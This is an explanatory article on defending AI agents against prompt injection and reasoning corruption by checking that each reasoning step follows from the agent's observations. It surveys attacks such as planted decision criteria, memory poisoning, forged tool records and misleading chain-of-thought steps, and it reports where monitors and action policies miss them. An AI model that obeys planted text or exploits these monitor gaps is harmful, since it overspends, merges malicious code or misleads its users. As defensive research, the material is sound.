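# Checking whether an AI agent's reasoning follows from its observations, as a defence against corrupted reasoning

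## How text an agent reads can corrupt its reasoning

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads something, writes out its reasoning, acts through a tool such as a browser or a payment system, and reads the result. It takes in a lot of text that neither its user nor its developer wrote, such as web pages, files, emails and the output of other programs.

Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can try to influence the agent. They can give it a new task or, less obviously, leave the task alone and distort its reasoning, so that it takes an action its user would have permitted but that it has no good reason to take. One proposed defence adds an auxiliary verifier, separate from the agent's own reasoning pass, which checks whether the agent's observations support each step of its written reasoning. Judging this defence requires some understanding of how planted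 text gets into the reasoning and what it means for an observation to support a step.

### The agent loop

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, divides an agent's loop into eight stages. The agent parses the request, retrieves documents or memories, forms intermediate judgements, plans, selects an action, executes it, reads the result, and may review its own output before it answers. Simple agents skip some of these stages, and most agents repeat others many times within one task.

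For most purposes, we can describe an agent as observing, reasoning and then acting. An observation is anything the agent receives from its environment, including tool outputs, screenshots and memories from earlier sessions. The stated reasoning is the text the agent writes before it acts or answers, often called its chain of thought.

Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* compares this cycle with the one the US Air Force colonel John Boyd described for fighter pilots: observe, orient, decide, act. Physics limited what a pilot's radar could show, and an enemy had to work hard to fool it, whereas anyone can write anything on a web page. An agent also can't simply avoid untrusted sources, because people usually deploy it to read them.

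A bad observation can also affect later steps. One tool's output often becomes the next tool's input, and some agents save notes that they retrieve weeks later. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA that uses ordinary queries to put malicious records into an agent's memory, without direct access to the memory store. It succeeded in 76.8% of attempts on average. When the agent later retrieves such a record, it appears as the agent's own past experience.

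### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes its input as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page the agent has just opened. Developers can separate these with labels or delimiters, but those are also tokens, and an attacker can imitate them. According to Schneier on Security, no mechanism marks a token's privileges. Whether the model treats a sentence as an instruction or as material to work on depends on its training and the context, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

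Prompt injection exploits that weakness. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in data the model reads, such as an email, a shared document or a hidden part of a web page. The user is innocent and usually unaware of the attack.

*From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), cites results from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of realistic tasks such as managing email and online banking. Indirect injections got OpenAI's GPT-4o to carry out the malicious tool call in up to 47.7% of cases. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate today. But more capable models are not necessarily safer. In two more recent benchmarks that Shahriar and colleagues review, both of which test attacks made through the tools agents connect to, the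 more capable models were more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

### Goal hijacking and reasoning corruption

Most work on prompt injection concerns goal hijacking, in which planted context makes the agent abandon its task for the attacker's. For example, an agent asked to summarise a document deletes files instead. In reasoning corruption, the agent still works on the user's task, but the planted context changes the facts, rules or inferences it relies on.

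*Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) defines one form of this corruption fairly strictly. The task instruction stays unchanged, no planted text contains a direct command to give a certain answer or do a different task, and the final answer still differs from the one the model gives on clean input. In the paper's example, an email filter picks up a false rule about what counts as spam. It still sorts spam, as its user wants, but lets through a message it would otherwise have caught.

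Their explanation for why models rely on planted criteria is plausible. When a task calls for judgement, models often write down criteria first and then base their answer on them. Planted criteria look just like criteria the model would have written itself, so it may use them without checking them.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, which had to spot spam, toxic comments and negative film reviews. They measured the share of previously correct decisions that the attack flipped. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, that share stayed above 90% on all three tasks, even when the prompt included extra protective instructions.

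Two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, train a model to keep instructions and data apart. StruQ gives trusted instructions their own channel and trains the model to obey only that channel. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injected commands. Against StruQ, planted criteria still flipped 47% to 59% of decisions, depending on the task, while no goal-hijacking attack succeeded more than 40% of the time. Against SecAlign, planted criteria flipped 55% of spam decisions but only 15% of those on toxic comments, and one goal-hijacking attack succeeded 85% of the time on spam. A defence against injected commands therefore gives weak protection against planted criteria, but the difference in success rate between the two kinds of attack varies a good deal with the defence and the task.

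Liu and colleagues also checked whether the model was still working on the user's task. They added small requirements to the spam filter's instructions, such as a particular output format, and counted how often Gemma met them. Under the planted criteria, it met three of the four requirements 98% of the time, and the fourth slightly more often than with no attack. Under the goal-hijacking attacks, it never met any requirement more than 49% of the time. Following a formatting request is only weak evidence that a model has the right goal, but the difference is large. A monitor that checks whether an agent has strayed from its task would have found little sign of the planted criteria.

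These results all come from one-shot classification, and Liu and colleagues caution that they may not carry over to agents that work through many steps. An agent that compares several sources might notice a strange rule, or it might repeat the rule until it looks established.

Reasoning corruption is also broader than their definition. It includes planted false facts as well as planted rules, and it need not change the final answer. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack that only alters how confident a retrieved text sounds. Depending on the direction of the change, the agent either used up to 194% more tokens on checking or settled on an answer too early and lost roughly 22% in accuracy.

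It is hard to say how common this is outside the laboratory. Shahriar and colleagues found 78 papers on threats that gave enough detail to identify the stage of the agent's loop where the failure appears. Reasoning was the most common stage, with 54 papers, compared with 41 for action selection, and some papers count towards both. But the 54 include many papers on jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, and the count reflects what researchers chose to study.

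### Entailment and true premises

The verifier relies on the logical concept of entailment. Premises entail a claim if the claim must be true whenever all the premises are true. For example, "the pharmacy is closed every Sunday" and "today is Sunday" together entail that the pharmacy is closed today.

An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, whether or not the premises are true. Suppose the pharmacy began opening on Sundays last month. The argument is still valid, but its first premise is now false, and anyone who relies on it goes without their medicine for a day. Logicians call a valid argument sound if all its premises are true.

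People often accept conclusions that their evidence makes likely but does not entail. Dark windows and a locked door make it likely that a pharmacy is closed, though the staff might be in the back during a power cut. For a verifier, a step in an agent's reasoning is supported if the premises the step is allowed to use entail it or, on a looser standard, make it probable.

An agent's conclusion can easily be false even when it follows from its premises, because other people supply so many of those premises. Schneier on Security makes the general point that a system can interpret its inputs accurately, respond to them properly and still be thoroughly corrupt if the inputs are corrupt.

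### The supplier example

A small purchase shows the different ways this can go wrong. A company tells its agent to order a part from the cheapest supplier with a valid safety certificate, for at most 5,000 euros. The agent opens three suppliers' pages.

| Supplier | Price | Safety certificate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4,800 euros | Yes, issued in 2025 |
| B | 4,100 euros | Yes, issued in 2024 and still valid |
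| C | 3,900 euros | None |

All three prices fit the budget. C has no certificate, and B is cheaper than A, so the task and the three pages together entail that the agent should order from B. But someone has planted text on A's page, and the agent orders from A. That can happen in at least four ways:

- Case 1: The agent writes that B has no certificate, although B's page shows one.
- Case 2: The agent adopts a rule from A's page that certificates issued before 2025 do not count.
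- Case 3: A's page falsely claims that the issuer has withdrawn B's certificate, and the agent believes it.
- Case 4: The agent reasons correctly to B, then orders from A.

In each case the company gets a certified part within its budget but pays 700 euros too much. The order looks ordinary, so a check on the action alone can miss the problem. Goal hijacking would probably be easier to spot here, because the agent might drop the purchase and send the company's payment details to a stranger. The list includes case 4 because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its action.

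### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal to check an agent's reasoning comes from surveys of agent security. Zhang and colleagues argue that filtering inputs is not enough, and they group defences for an agent's internal processes into three kinds: hardening the boundary between instructions and data, protecting the integrity of the agent's memory, and monitoring the reasoning itself. In support of monitoring, they cite BadChain, an attack that inserts misleading steps into a model's chain of thought while the whole still reads coherently. Filtering inputs and outputs relies on the reasoning between them being trustworthy, which it isn't under an attack like BadChain.

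Zhang and colleagues mention several ways to monitor the reasoning. A smaller supervisory model can watch it for signs of drift. A translator can turn the steps into formal logic for a program to check. This gives firmer guarantees but takes far more computation, and so far it works only in restricted domains. The system can also look for passages where the model shows signs of uncertainty and examine them more closely. Zhang and colleagues put the added delay from a supervisory model at under 10%, but they cite no measurement, so this figure is best read as a rough expectation.

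Shahriar and colleagues don't call for this directly, but their counts suggest the same gap. Of 92 papers that propose or evaluate a defence, 72 place the main defence before the agent starts to reason, and 20 place it afterwards. The most common strategy, appearing in 49 of the papers, is to use a second model as a monitor. As Shahriar and colleagues describe it, the monitor typically looks at inputs and proposed actions, which it can do without checking whether each step in between follows from what the agent saw.

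Researchers have begun to build checkers that test whether an agent's reasoning follows from its observations. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) describes an auditor that checks an agent's reasoning before the agent acts on it. The auditor compares each step with the stated assumptions, the intermediate facts already verified, and evidence such as retrieved documents or tool outputs. It scores how well these support the step. If the score is below a threshold, it flags the step and the type of fault so that a later stage can repair it. The paper calls steps that pass "faithful", but "supported" is a safer word because other researchers use "faithful" for reasoning that reflects what really produced the action. Case 4 shows that an agent's reasoning can be supported without being faithful in that sense.

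## What checks on the final action catch and what they miss

A final-action policy is a rule or model that allows or blocks each action an agent proposes. Before a tool call runs, the policy compares the tool's name and arguments with the user's request or with limits a developer has set. For a payment, the arguments might include the payee and the amount. The simplest policies ignore the agent's reasons, so a persuasive argument on a web page can't change what they allow.

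*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) sorts checks on the final action by how they reach a verdict. Syntactic checks validate or clean up the arguments before the tool runs. Capability and data-flow checks restrict which tools or data an action may use. Semantic checks ask a second model to judge whether the call fits the user's intent. Ordinary code can do the first two kinds and gives the same answer every time, but a semantic check is subject to the errors of the model it uses.

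### Comparing the action with a plan

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) combines a fixed rule with a second model. It assumes that the user's request is clean but that anything the agent reads afterwards may not be. A separate model, the isolated planner, therefore receives only the request and descriptions of the available tools, and lists the actions the task should need. The planner never receives text from web pages, so that text can't influence the list.

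PlanGuard then compares each action the agent proposes with the list:

- If the tool and its arguments exactly match an entry, the action passes.
- If the tool does not appear on the list, PlanGuard blocks the action.
- If the tool appears but the arguments differ, a second model called the intent verifier decides.

The intent verifier is there because language models rarely write the same thing in exactly the same way. The planner might put "last_week" where the agent puts "lastweek", and an exact comparison would block a harmless call.

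Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which planted text tries to make an agent misuse its tools. They told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so that its safety training would not hide the effect of the defence. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time without PlanGuard and never with it. The exact comparison alone also stopped every attack, but its false alarm rate was 27% on one part of the benchmark and 38% on the other. Adding the intent verifier reduced the overall false alarm rate to 1.49%.

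The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because InjecAgent has 17 tools for the user's tasks and 62 for the attacker's, so an attack tends to show up as a tool that the planner never listed. Many requests to agents are like "Pay the bill in the email", where the planner can list a payment but isn't allowed to read the email that contains the right payee and amount. Gong and Deng acknowledge that PlanGuard has more trouble with such requests.

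The intent verifier decides such requests, and its inputs include the agent's own written reasoning. That reasoning can help it recognise an innocent mismatch. But if planted text has already corrupted the reasoning, the verifier receives a fluent justification for the wrong payee. Gong and Deng criticise an earlier defence for much the same reason, because poisoned context can manipulate a model's analysis of its own intent. They do consider an attacker who smuggles text to the verifier inside a tool's arguments, and reply that format checks on fields such as dates and amounts would make this difficult. That reply doesn't cover the reasoning, which is free text.

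### Comparing the action with the user's goal

Other checks do not use a plan. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, an experimental monitor that Meta released as part of an open-source set of guardrails. After each action, a language model receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, and the latest action with the reasoning behind it. It then judges whether the agent is pursuing a goal other than the user's.

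Meta's own benchmark has 600 scenarios set in simulated smartphone apps, half of which contain planted instructions. When AlignmentCheck ran on the larger Llama models, it had a recall of over 80% and a false alarm rate below 4%. Llama 4 Maverick had the best balance, with a recall of about 83% and a false alarm rate of about 2.5%. The smallest models raised far more false alarms.

Chennabasappa and colleagues also ran AlignmentCheck on recorded agent runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking and similar tasks. It cut attack success from 17.6% to 2.9%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 47.7% to 43.1%. The attackers in those recordings could not adapt to the monitor, and they all used one style of attack, a planted block of "important instructions". This is decent evidence that AlignmentCheck stops familiar goal hijacking, but little evidence about how it handles subtler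 attacks.

AlignmentCheck reads the chain of thought, so in a sense it already monitors reasoning. But it tests whether the agent is still working for the user, not whether the agent's observations support what it writes. It couldn't test the latter because it doesn't receive the tool outputs, which Chennabasappa and colleagues leave out to keep planted text away from the monitor. When an agent misreports a web page, the monitor therefore can't compare the report with the page. Its instructions are also lenient, since it must pass doubtful cases and any action that relates to the goal, even if the action doesn't directly serve it.

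Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, make the same kind of leniency explicit. A model extracts the user's tasks from the request. It then takes each further instruction *e*, including each of the agent's tool calls, and scores how much it contributes to each user task *t*, from 0 for nothing to 1 for a direct contribution. The total is

S(e) = Σₜ s(e, t)

and Task Shield flags *e* only if S(e) = 0. With OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, this reduced the success of the strongest attack from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent also completed more of its users' tasks under attack, 69.8% against 50.1%, presumably because it spent less effort on the attacker's. Still, an action that contributes anything at all to the user's task scores above zero. Reasoning corruption typically produces exactly such actions.

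### The order from supplier A

In the purchasing example, the agent should have bought a part from supplier B for 4,100 euros, but ordered it from A for 4,800 after reading planted text. Suppose the company has a sensible policy that lets the agent use only the purchasing tool, spend at most 5,000 euros, and buy only from approved suppliers, who include A and B but not the uncertified C.

The order from A uses the purchasing tool, costs less than 5,000 euros and goes to an approved supplier, so the policy allows it. The result is the same whether the agent misread B's page, adopted a false rule, believed a false claim, or reasoned correctly and then did something else, because the proposed action is identical each time.

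PlanGuard would probably do little better. Its planner could list a purchase but not name the supplier, so the intent verifier would have to decide whether the order was acceptable. If the agent has written that B has no valid certificate and that A is therefore the cheapest qualifying supplier, an order from A looks like what the user wanted. AlignmentCheck would treat the order as closely related to the goal, and Task Shield would give it a positive score.

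A model that reads both the reasoning and the action can sometimes catch these errors, but not reliably. It has a fair chance of noticing if the agent concludes that it should order from B and then orders from A. It might also notice a false rule about certificates if the agent happens to write that the rule came from a seller's page.

The company could write a stricter policy that looks up all three prices and certificates and blocks any order except the cheapest one that qualifies. With correct data, this would stop the order from A. But the policy would have to use the evidence to redo the comparison, so it would no longer check the action alone, and the company would need a similar rule for every kind of decision the agent makes. An auxiliary verifier might be able to check these decisions without a custom rule for each kind.

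### Planted criteria and defences trained against commands

Liu and colleagues' experiments on planted criteria appear to confirm that existing defences miss reasoning corruption. This table compares the share of previously correct decisions flipped by their attack with the share flipped by the most successful of six goal-hijacking attacks under each defence.

| Defence | Task | Planted criteria | Best goal-hijacking attack |
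|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Toxic comments | 47.3% | 18.1% |
| StruQ | Negative reviews | 56.1% | 11.0% |
| StruQ | Spam | 58.9% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | Toxic comments | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| SecAlign | Negative reviews | 22.8% | 3.7% |
| SecAlign | Spam | 55.3% | 84.8% |

The results are consistent for StruQ but not for SecAlign, because of one goal-hijacking method, Topic Attack. This method uses invented conversational turns to lead the model gradually to the attacker's instruction. Against SecAlign, it did much better than planted criteria on spam and equally well on toxic comments.

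The way Liu and colleagues build their attack helps explain why it works. The attacker's model reads labelled examples and lists the reasons for each label. A clustering program reduces these to 20 typical criteria. The attacker's model then picks criteria for the correct label that the target message does not meet. It can nearly always find some, because the criteria are rules of thumb. Plenty of spam lacks a generic greeting, for example. The planted text contains a rule that only messages meeting the chosen criteria count as spam, a check of the message against them, and the conclusion that it is harmless.

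Much of the attack's effect comes from the worked argument. For Gemma-3-27B on the spam task, with no defence, the full attack flipped 96.1% of correct decisions. Planting the criteria without the argument flipped only 45.5%. Keeping the argument but choosing the criteria at random flipped 89.9%, even though the argument then often made less sense.

This attack could be seen as command injection, because the planted text is framed as an instruction and states a verdict. Liu and colleagues tried a weaker version without the verdict or the special tags, and success fell only slightly, to 92.3%. They also planted meaningless filler of the same length as the original attack, which flipped 30.7% of decisions. They take this as confirmation that the criteria matter and not the length. That seems right, but nearly a third of correct decisions still flip when the attacker plants nothing meaningful.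 They report the filler test only for an undefended model and for defences that add warnings to the prompt, so it is unclear how much of the attack's success under StruQ and SecAlign comes from similar disruption.

The study's bigger limitation is that it didn't test an action policy, so its results don't show that such a policy fails. StruQ and SecAlign work through training and don't inspect proposed actions, and the models only classified text, without tools.

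An action policy could not have helped here, because "spam" and "not spam" are both permitted answers. A monitor of the agent's goal would probably have struggled too, because Gemma kept following the user's other instructions, but Liu and colleagues did not run one. The results also don't show that a check on reasoning would do better, since an entailment check that accepts the planted criteria as premises may also accept the conclusion.

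One existing detection method, the Focus Score, did respond to the attack. It measures how much of a model's attention goes to the original instruction, where attention is the internal weighting that determines which parts of the input the model draws on. The score was high on clean inputs and dropped under planted criteria on all three tasks, though less than under goal hijacking. Liu and colleagues conclude that attention is still a reliable signal when the task stays the same. They show that the scores separate clean inputs from attacked ones, but they don't report recall (the share of attacks caught) or a false alarm rate. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through an online service usually lacks.

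### Tests on agents that use tools

Researchers have since run more direct tests. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases. In each, an agent with tools keeps its task, but someone with a legitimate role in the environment plants text that distorts one decision. The agent is a company's internal assistant, the maintainer of a software project, or the judge of disputes between buyers and sellers.

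In one case a buyer has received a damaged item, and the order record authorises a refund of $899.99. The buyer wants $1,074.99 and can plant that figure in the evidence for the dispute. The benchmark varies which of the agent's beliefs the planted text targets:

| Target | What the planted text claims |
|---|---|
| Objective | The agent should refund $1,074.99 |
| Decision rule | Policy adds a $175 repair cost to such refunds |
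| Consequences | A smaller refund will trigger a chargeback |
| Available actions | The system can't process a smaller amount |
| Reading of an observation | The $899.99 on display leaves out a repair allowance |
| Current state | The authorised total is $1,074.99 |

All six lead to the same overpayment. The false rule resembles the planted certificate rule in the supplier example, and the false state resembles the claim that B has lost its certificate. In every case, the user's request either determines the decision or names the record or procedure that determines it, so the agent has enough information to reject the planted claim.

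Across five models with no defence, attacks on the decision rule, the available actions and the current state succeeded more often on average than attacks on the objective. A tool policy reduced attack success only slightly, from 17.0% to 15.4%. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the attacks mostly use tools the task requires and change values the agent learns only during the task. In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm is in free text, such as the body of an email, which policies generally don't constrain.

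Defences that look for suspicious text have a related gap. One that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of attacks on the objective to 2.4%, but attacks on the reading of observations still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and those on the current state 12.1%. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Prompt Guard 2, the text classifier that Meta ships alongside AlignmentCheck. Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at picking out emails that claim an authorisation the user never gave, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A harmless email and a manipulative one can differ by a single clause, and telling them apart requires knowing the user's actual instructions.

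The results from Zhang, Bertran and colleagues are the best evidence so far that action checks miss reasoning corruption in agents. But undefended agents resisted about five attacks in six, and the models tested, which include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, are no longer the strongest available. Agents might do worse in practice, though, because users seldom spell out which record should decide a question.

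Shopping agents face a problem very similar to the supplier example. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) studies agents that pay through AP2, a payment protocol for agents, and read product descriptions written by merchants. In one attack, the description names another person's account, and the agent fetches that person's payment method. A structural check can catch this by comparing the account with the user. In another attack, the merchant makes a factual claim about a product's availability or its place in a product line, which leads the agent to conclude that it should buy a more expensive item. The cart then passes a structural check because it contains a real product at its displayed price. The factual attack also worked on models that resisted planted instructions. The reported success rates come from a search for the most effective wording against an undefended agent,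 so they are closer to a worst case than to an everyday rate.

The attacker may do nothing that looks like hacking. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) considers a lawful seller who makes a false claim about a competitor's listing, much as A does about B. The claim contains no instruction, so a defence that searches for instructions will miss it.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that corrupt a different kind of fact, namely who wrote a piece of text or what a tool returned. For example, an email program delivers each message as a record with separate fields for the sender and the body. The attacker writes text in the body that looks like the start of a new record with a forged sender. An ordinary program would treat this text as part of the body, but a language model often takes it for a second email from someone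 the user trusts, even when the email program has altered the punctuation to prevent this.

Across six models, this trick worked 31% to 43% of the time on data in JSON, a common format for records, and 33% to 100% of the time on web page data. When Choi and colleagues tested existing defences for agents, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time. They also demonstrated attacks on commercial products, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one attack, a forged tool result leads a coding agent to treat a code change as one it has already reviewed, and the agent merges malicious code. A policy that checks the action would allow this merge if the user had asked the agent to review and merge changes.

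### What action policies still guarantee

Action policies are still worth keeping because they stop forbidden acts whatever the reasoning was, including reasoning that a verifier has wrongly approved. In *ToolFence* (2026), a poisoned tool output leads the agent to propose a payment and a data transfer to a stranger. The system blocks both because it has created permissions only for recipients the user approved, so it doesn't need to trace how the stranger got into the agent's plans. The agent then makes the payment the user wanted.

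Policies can also be quite precise about the arguments of a tool call. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to buy a MacBook again with the best of several old discount codes. Planted text adds a pencil set to the cart. The system allows the purchasing tool but blocks the pencil set because nothing in the user's request could have led to its product number.

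Developers can enforce many such limits with ordinary code. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents and defences against them, describes AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that consist of a trigger, a condition and a response. The program that enforces these rules intercepts the agent at fixed points and can end the run or correct an action before the agent takes it. A rule that caps a payment at 5,000 euros will hold even if a model misjudges a persuasive paragraph.

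Such a cap also limits how much corrupted reasoning can cost. Under the company's policy, an attacker with complete control over the agent's reasoning could make it overpay by at most 900 euros on this order, the gap between the 5,000-euro limit and B's price, and the company would still get a certified part. For an occasional purchase, the company may reasonably accept that risk rather than pay for an auxiliary verifier.

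The argument is weaker when small losses repeat. A company that overpays by 700 euros on each of 200 orders a year loses 140,000 euros, even though no single order looks wrong. The argument is weaker still when the permitted actions include a disastrous one, as with the agent that is allowed to merge code.

Stricter policies can catch more attacks, but they can also block legitimate tasks. One approach is to track where each value came from and let only trusted sources set values such as the payee. CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind, depends on developers specifying its policies correctly, and *SoK* notes that a series of individually permitted data flows can still be harmful in combination. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) compared several checks on 20 attacked and 20 benign tasks adapted from AgentDojo. Its own system and a check modelled on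 CaMeL both blocked every attack but allowed only 75% of the benign tasks. In a separate test, a trusted document contained a block of text from an outside source. A check based on provenance alone let through all 40 attacks because no label marked that text as external. These tests were small and used fixed tool calls, so the exact rates matter less than how the provenance check failed.

Some recent defences also examine the evidence behind an action. ARGUS, one of the seven defences in the benchmark by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, allows a state-changing action only if the user's request, or content it has not flagged as anomalous, supports that action. ARGUS is close to an auxiliary verifier, but it checks support for the action rather than for each step of reasoning. As Zhang, Bertran and colleagues point out, it must still correctly identify which content is benign.

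## Preparing the reasoning and the evidence for checking

An agent usually writes its reasoning as loose prose, and in one sentence it can describe a web page's content, draw a conclusion from it and state the next action. Before an auxiliary verifier can judge this reasoning, a program has to split it into separate claims and identify which evidence each claim may rest on. Mistakes in this step are easy to miss because the verifier still returns a verdict, even if it has checked the wrong claim or used the wrong evidence.

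### Splitting the reasoning into claims

Suppose the purchasing agent writes, "B is cheaper than A but has no certificate, so I'll go with A." The sentence contains a price comparison, a claim about B's certificate and a decision. Only the claim about the certificate misstates the evidence, and a single verdict on the whole sentence wouldn't show which part was wrong. Most methods for splitting text come from fact-checking.

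It is not obvious how small the claims should be. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York. The sentence splits naturally into one claim per state, but a program could keep splitting it until it produced claims as small as "California exists".

Very small claims also lose their qualifications, such as the date on which something was true. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps each qualification attached to its core claim but scores it separately. A sentence that gives the right population for France but the wrong year earns partial credit, and the verdict identifies the year as the error. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores were slightly closer to human judgements than those of two earlier methods. With the main model, the average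 error was 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.085 and 0.090. For an agent, locating the error is probably more useful than the partial credit, because whether a certificate is valid can depend on the date.

Each claim also has to make sense on its own, so the program must replace words like "it" and "the other one" with what they refer to. Metropolitansky and Larson's system, Claimify, does this before it splits a sentence. If the context doesn't make clear what a word refers to, Claimify labels the sentence as ambiguous and sets it aside. Under the prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model may replace a pronoun only if the full name appears in the question or the context, and it must stop if several reasonable readings remain.

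Setting aside an ambiguous sentence is sensible in fact-checking but risky in a verifier. Suppose the agent has discussed B and C and then writes, "It has no certificate." The sentence is true of C and false of B. If the agent meant B, a program that guesses C turns an error into a true claim, and a program that skips the sentence leaves the error unchecked. It would be safer to mark the step as unsupported until the agent restates it.

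Omissions are a more widespread problem, and the verifier can't check what the splitter leaves out. Metropolitansky and Larson had a language model compare Claimify's claims with the original text, and it judged that the text entailed 99% of them. But the claims covered only 88% of the verifiable information in the sentences. VeriScore, a rival method, did equally well on entailment but covered only 56%. These tests used a chatbot's answers, so the rates for agent reasoning may differ.

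### Sorting the claims

Different kinds of claim need different checks:

| Type | Example | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Report of an observation | B's page shows no certificate | The page |
| Inference | A is the cheapest eligible supplier | Earlier steps and observations |
| Background knowledge | Safety certificates can expire | General knowledge |
| Decision rule | Certificates issued before 2025 do not count | The task, and policies from people entitled to set them |
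| Plan | I will compare the prices first | The user's goal and what the agent is able to do |

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), a benchmark for verifiers, similarly distinguishes between steps that must follow from outside evidence and steps that must follow from earlier steps. Some steps must follow from both. For example, "B costs 4,100 euros, so it is 700 euros cheaper than A" takes B's price from outside evidence and subtracts it from A's price, which was given in an earlier step.

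Background knowledge is hard to check against the agent's observations because they may not include it. A strict verifier will flag harmless common sense, but a more lenient one lets an attacker get claims accepted by making them sound like common sense.

Plans and rules can't be tested like reports of fact. "I will compare the prices first" doesn't describe the suppliers' pages, so no page can make it true or false. The useful checks are whether the plan serves the user's goal and whether its preconditions hold. A plan may also contain a factual claim, as in "I'll order from A because B has no certificate". The program should extract that claim and test it against B's page.

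A page can contain a rule word for word without giving the agent any reason to follow it. In Case 2, A's page states that certificates issued before 2025 do not count. This supports the report "A's page states this rule" but not the rule itself, because a seller has no authority over how the company chooses its suppliers. To check the rule, the verifier has to look at what the company asked for.

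Fact-checking tools often discard this material. Claimify's first stage drops anything it classifies as unverifiable, including recommendations about what someone should do. A developer who reused this stage unchanged might lose the planted rule in Case 2 before the check began.

### The support score and the unsupported share

*Verify Before You Commit* gives a formal definition of support for a step. Let *x* be the task, and let the reasoning consist of steps s₁ to s_L. For step s_l, let H_l be the earlier steps and E_l the evidence available to the agent at that point. The support score is

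Γ(s_l | x, H_l, E_l), a number from 0 to 1

where 0 means no support and 1 means full support. A language model or a trained classifier usually produces the score. Because E_l includes only what the agent had at the time, a page it opened later can't justify an earlier guess.

The unsupported share, U, is the fraction of steps whose score falls below a threshold ε:

U = (number of steps with Γ < ε) / L

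The paper sets ε at 0.5 and distinguishes six types of fault, such as missing assumptions, circular reasoning and contradictions.

The value of U depends on which premises the verifier admits. In Case 1, the agent wrongly writes that B has no certificate. Its reasoning might have five steps:

| Step | Only the task and observations count | Earlier steps also count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The budget is 5,000 euros | Supported | Supported |
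| 2. C costs 3,900 euros and has no certificate | Supported | Supported |
| 3. A costs 4,800 euros and has a valid certificate | Supported | Supported |
| 4. B has no certificate | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| 5. A is the cheapest eligible supplier | Unsupported | Supported |
| **U** | **2/5** | **1/5** |

Step 5 is a good inference if steps 1 to 4 count as premises, but it fails if only the task and the suppliers' pages count, because B's page shows a valid certificate and a lower price.

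Combining the two premise sets can produce a contradiction, as it does if the verifier receives both B's page and step 4 as premises for step 5. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every conclusion. A language model acting as verifier would probably rely on only one of the two premises, possibly the wrong one. The verifier should therefore drop an earlier step from the premises once that step fails its own check.

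U also depends on the length of the trace. Suppose the same error occurs in a trace of 20 steps, with earlier steps counting as premises and the other 19 steps supported. U is then 1/20, or 5%. A company that blocked any trace with U above 10% would block the five-step version and allow the 20-step version, although both end in the same wrong order.

An average over steps can differ widely from a verdict on the whole trace. In *Verify Before You Commit*, a small Llama model reasoned step by step through questions that require several documents. On one set of questions, the auditor flagged 27% of the steps, but about 75% of the traces contained at least one fault.

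*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* instead counts a chain as correct only if every relevant step is correct. Under this standard, an error counts however long the trace is, but false alarms are also more common. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and these mistakes are independent, it will flag 64% of clean 20-step traces and 23% of clean five-step traces. Applying the strict standard only to steps that matter to the action therefore helps reduce false alarms.

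### Tracing the steps on which the action depends

Finding those steps requires a record of which steps depend on which. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had language models produce such a record for solutions to maths problems. They define a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps sufficient to verify it. Linking every step to its premises turns the solution into a graph. A model then checks the logic of each step using only its premises.

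Mukherjee and colleagues call a step an accumulation error if it is valid in itself but rests on a false premise. Step 5 in Case 1 is an example. This label is more informative than a choice between 1/5 and 2/5, because a reader can use it to trace the wrong conclusion back to the claim about B's certificate.

The larger models found roughly 90% or more of the premises. Using only the premises instead of all the preceding text improved error-detection accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. The improvement was especially large for accumulation errors. On one set of wrong answers to school maths problems, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12% of these errors when given the full text and 58% when given only the premises it had picked out. But its accuracy on correct steps fell from 97% to 89%, so the method also raises more false alarms.

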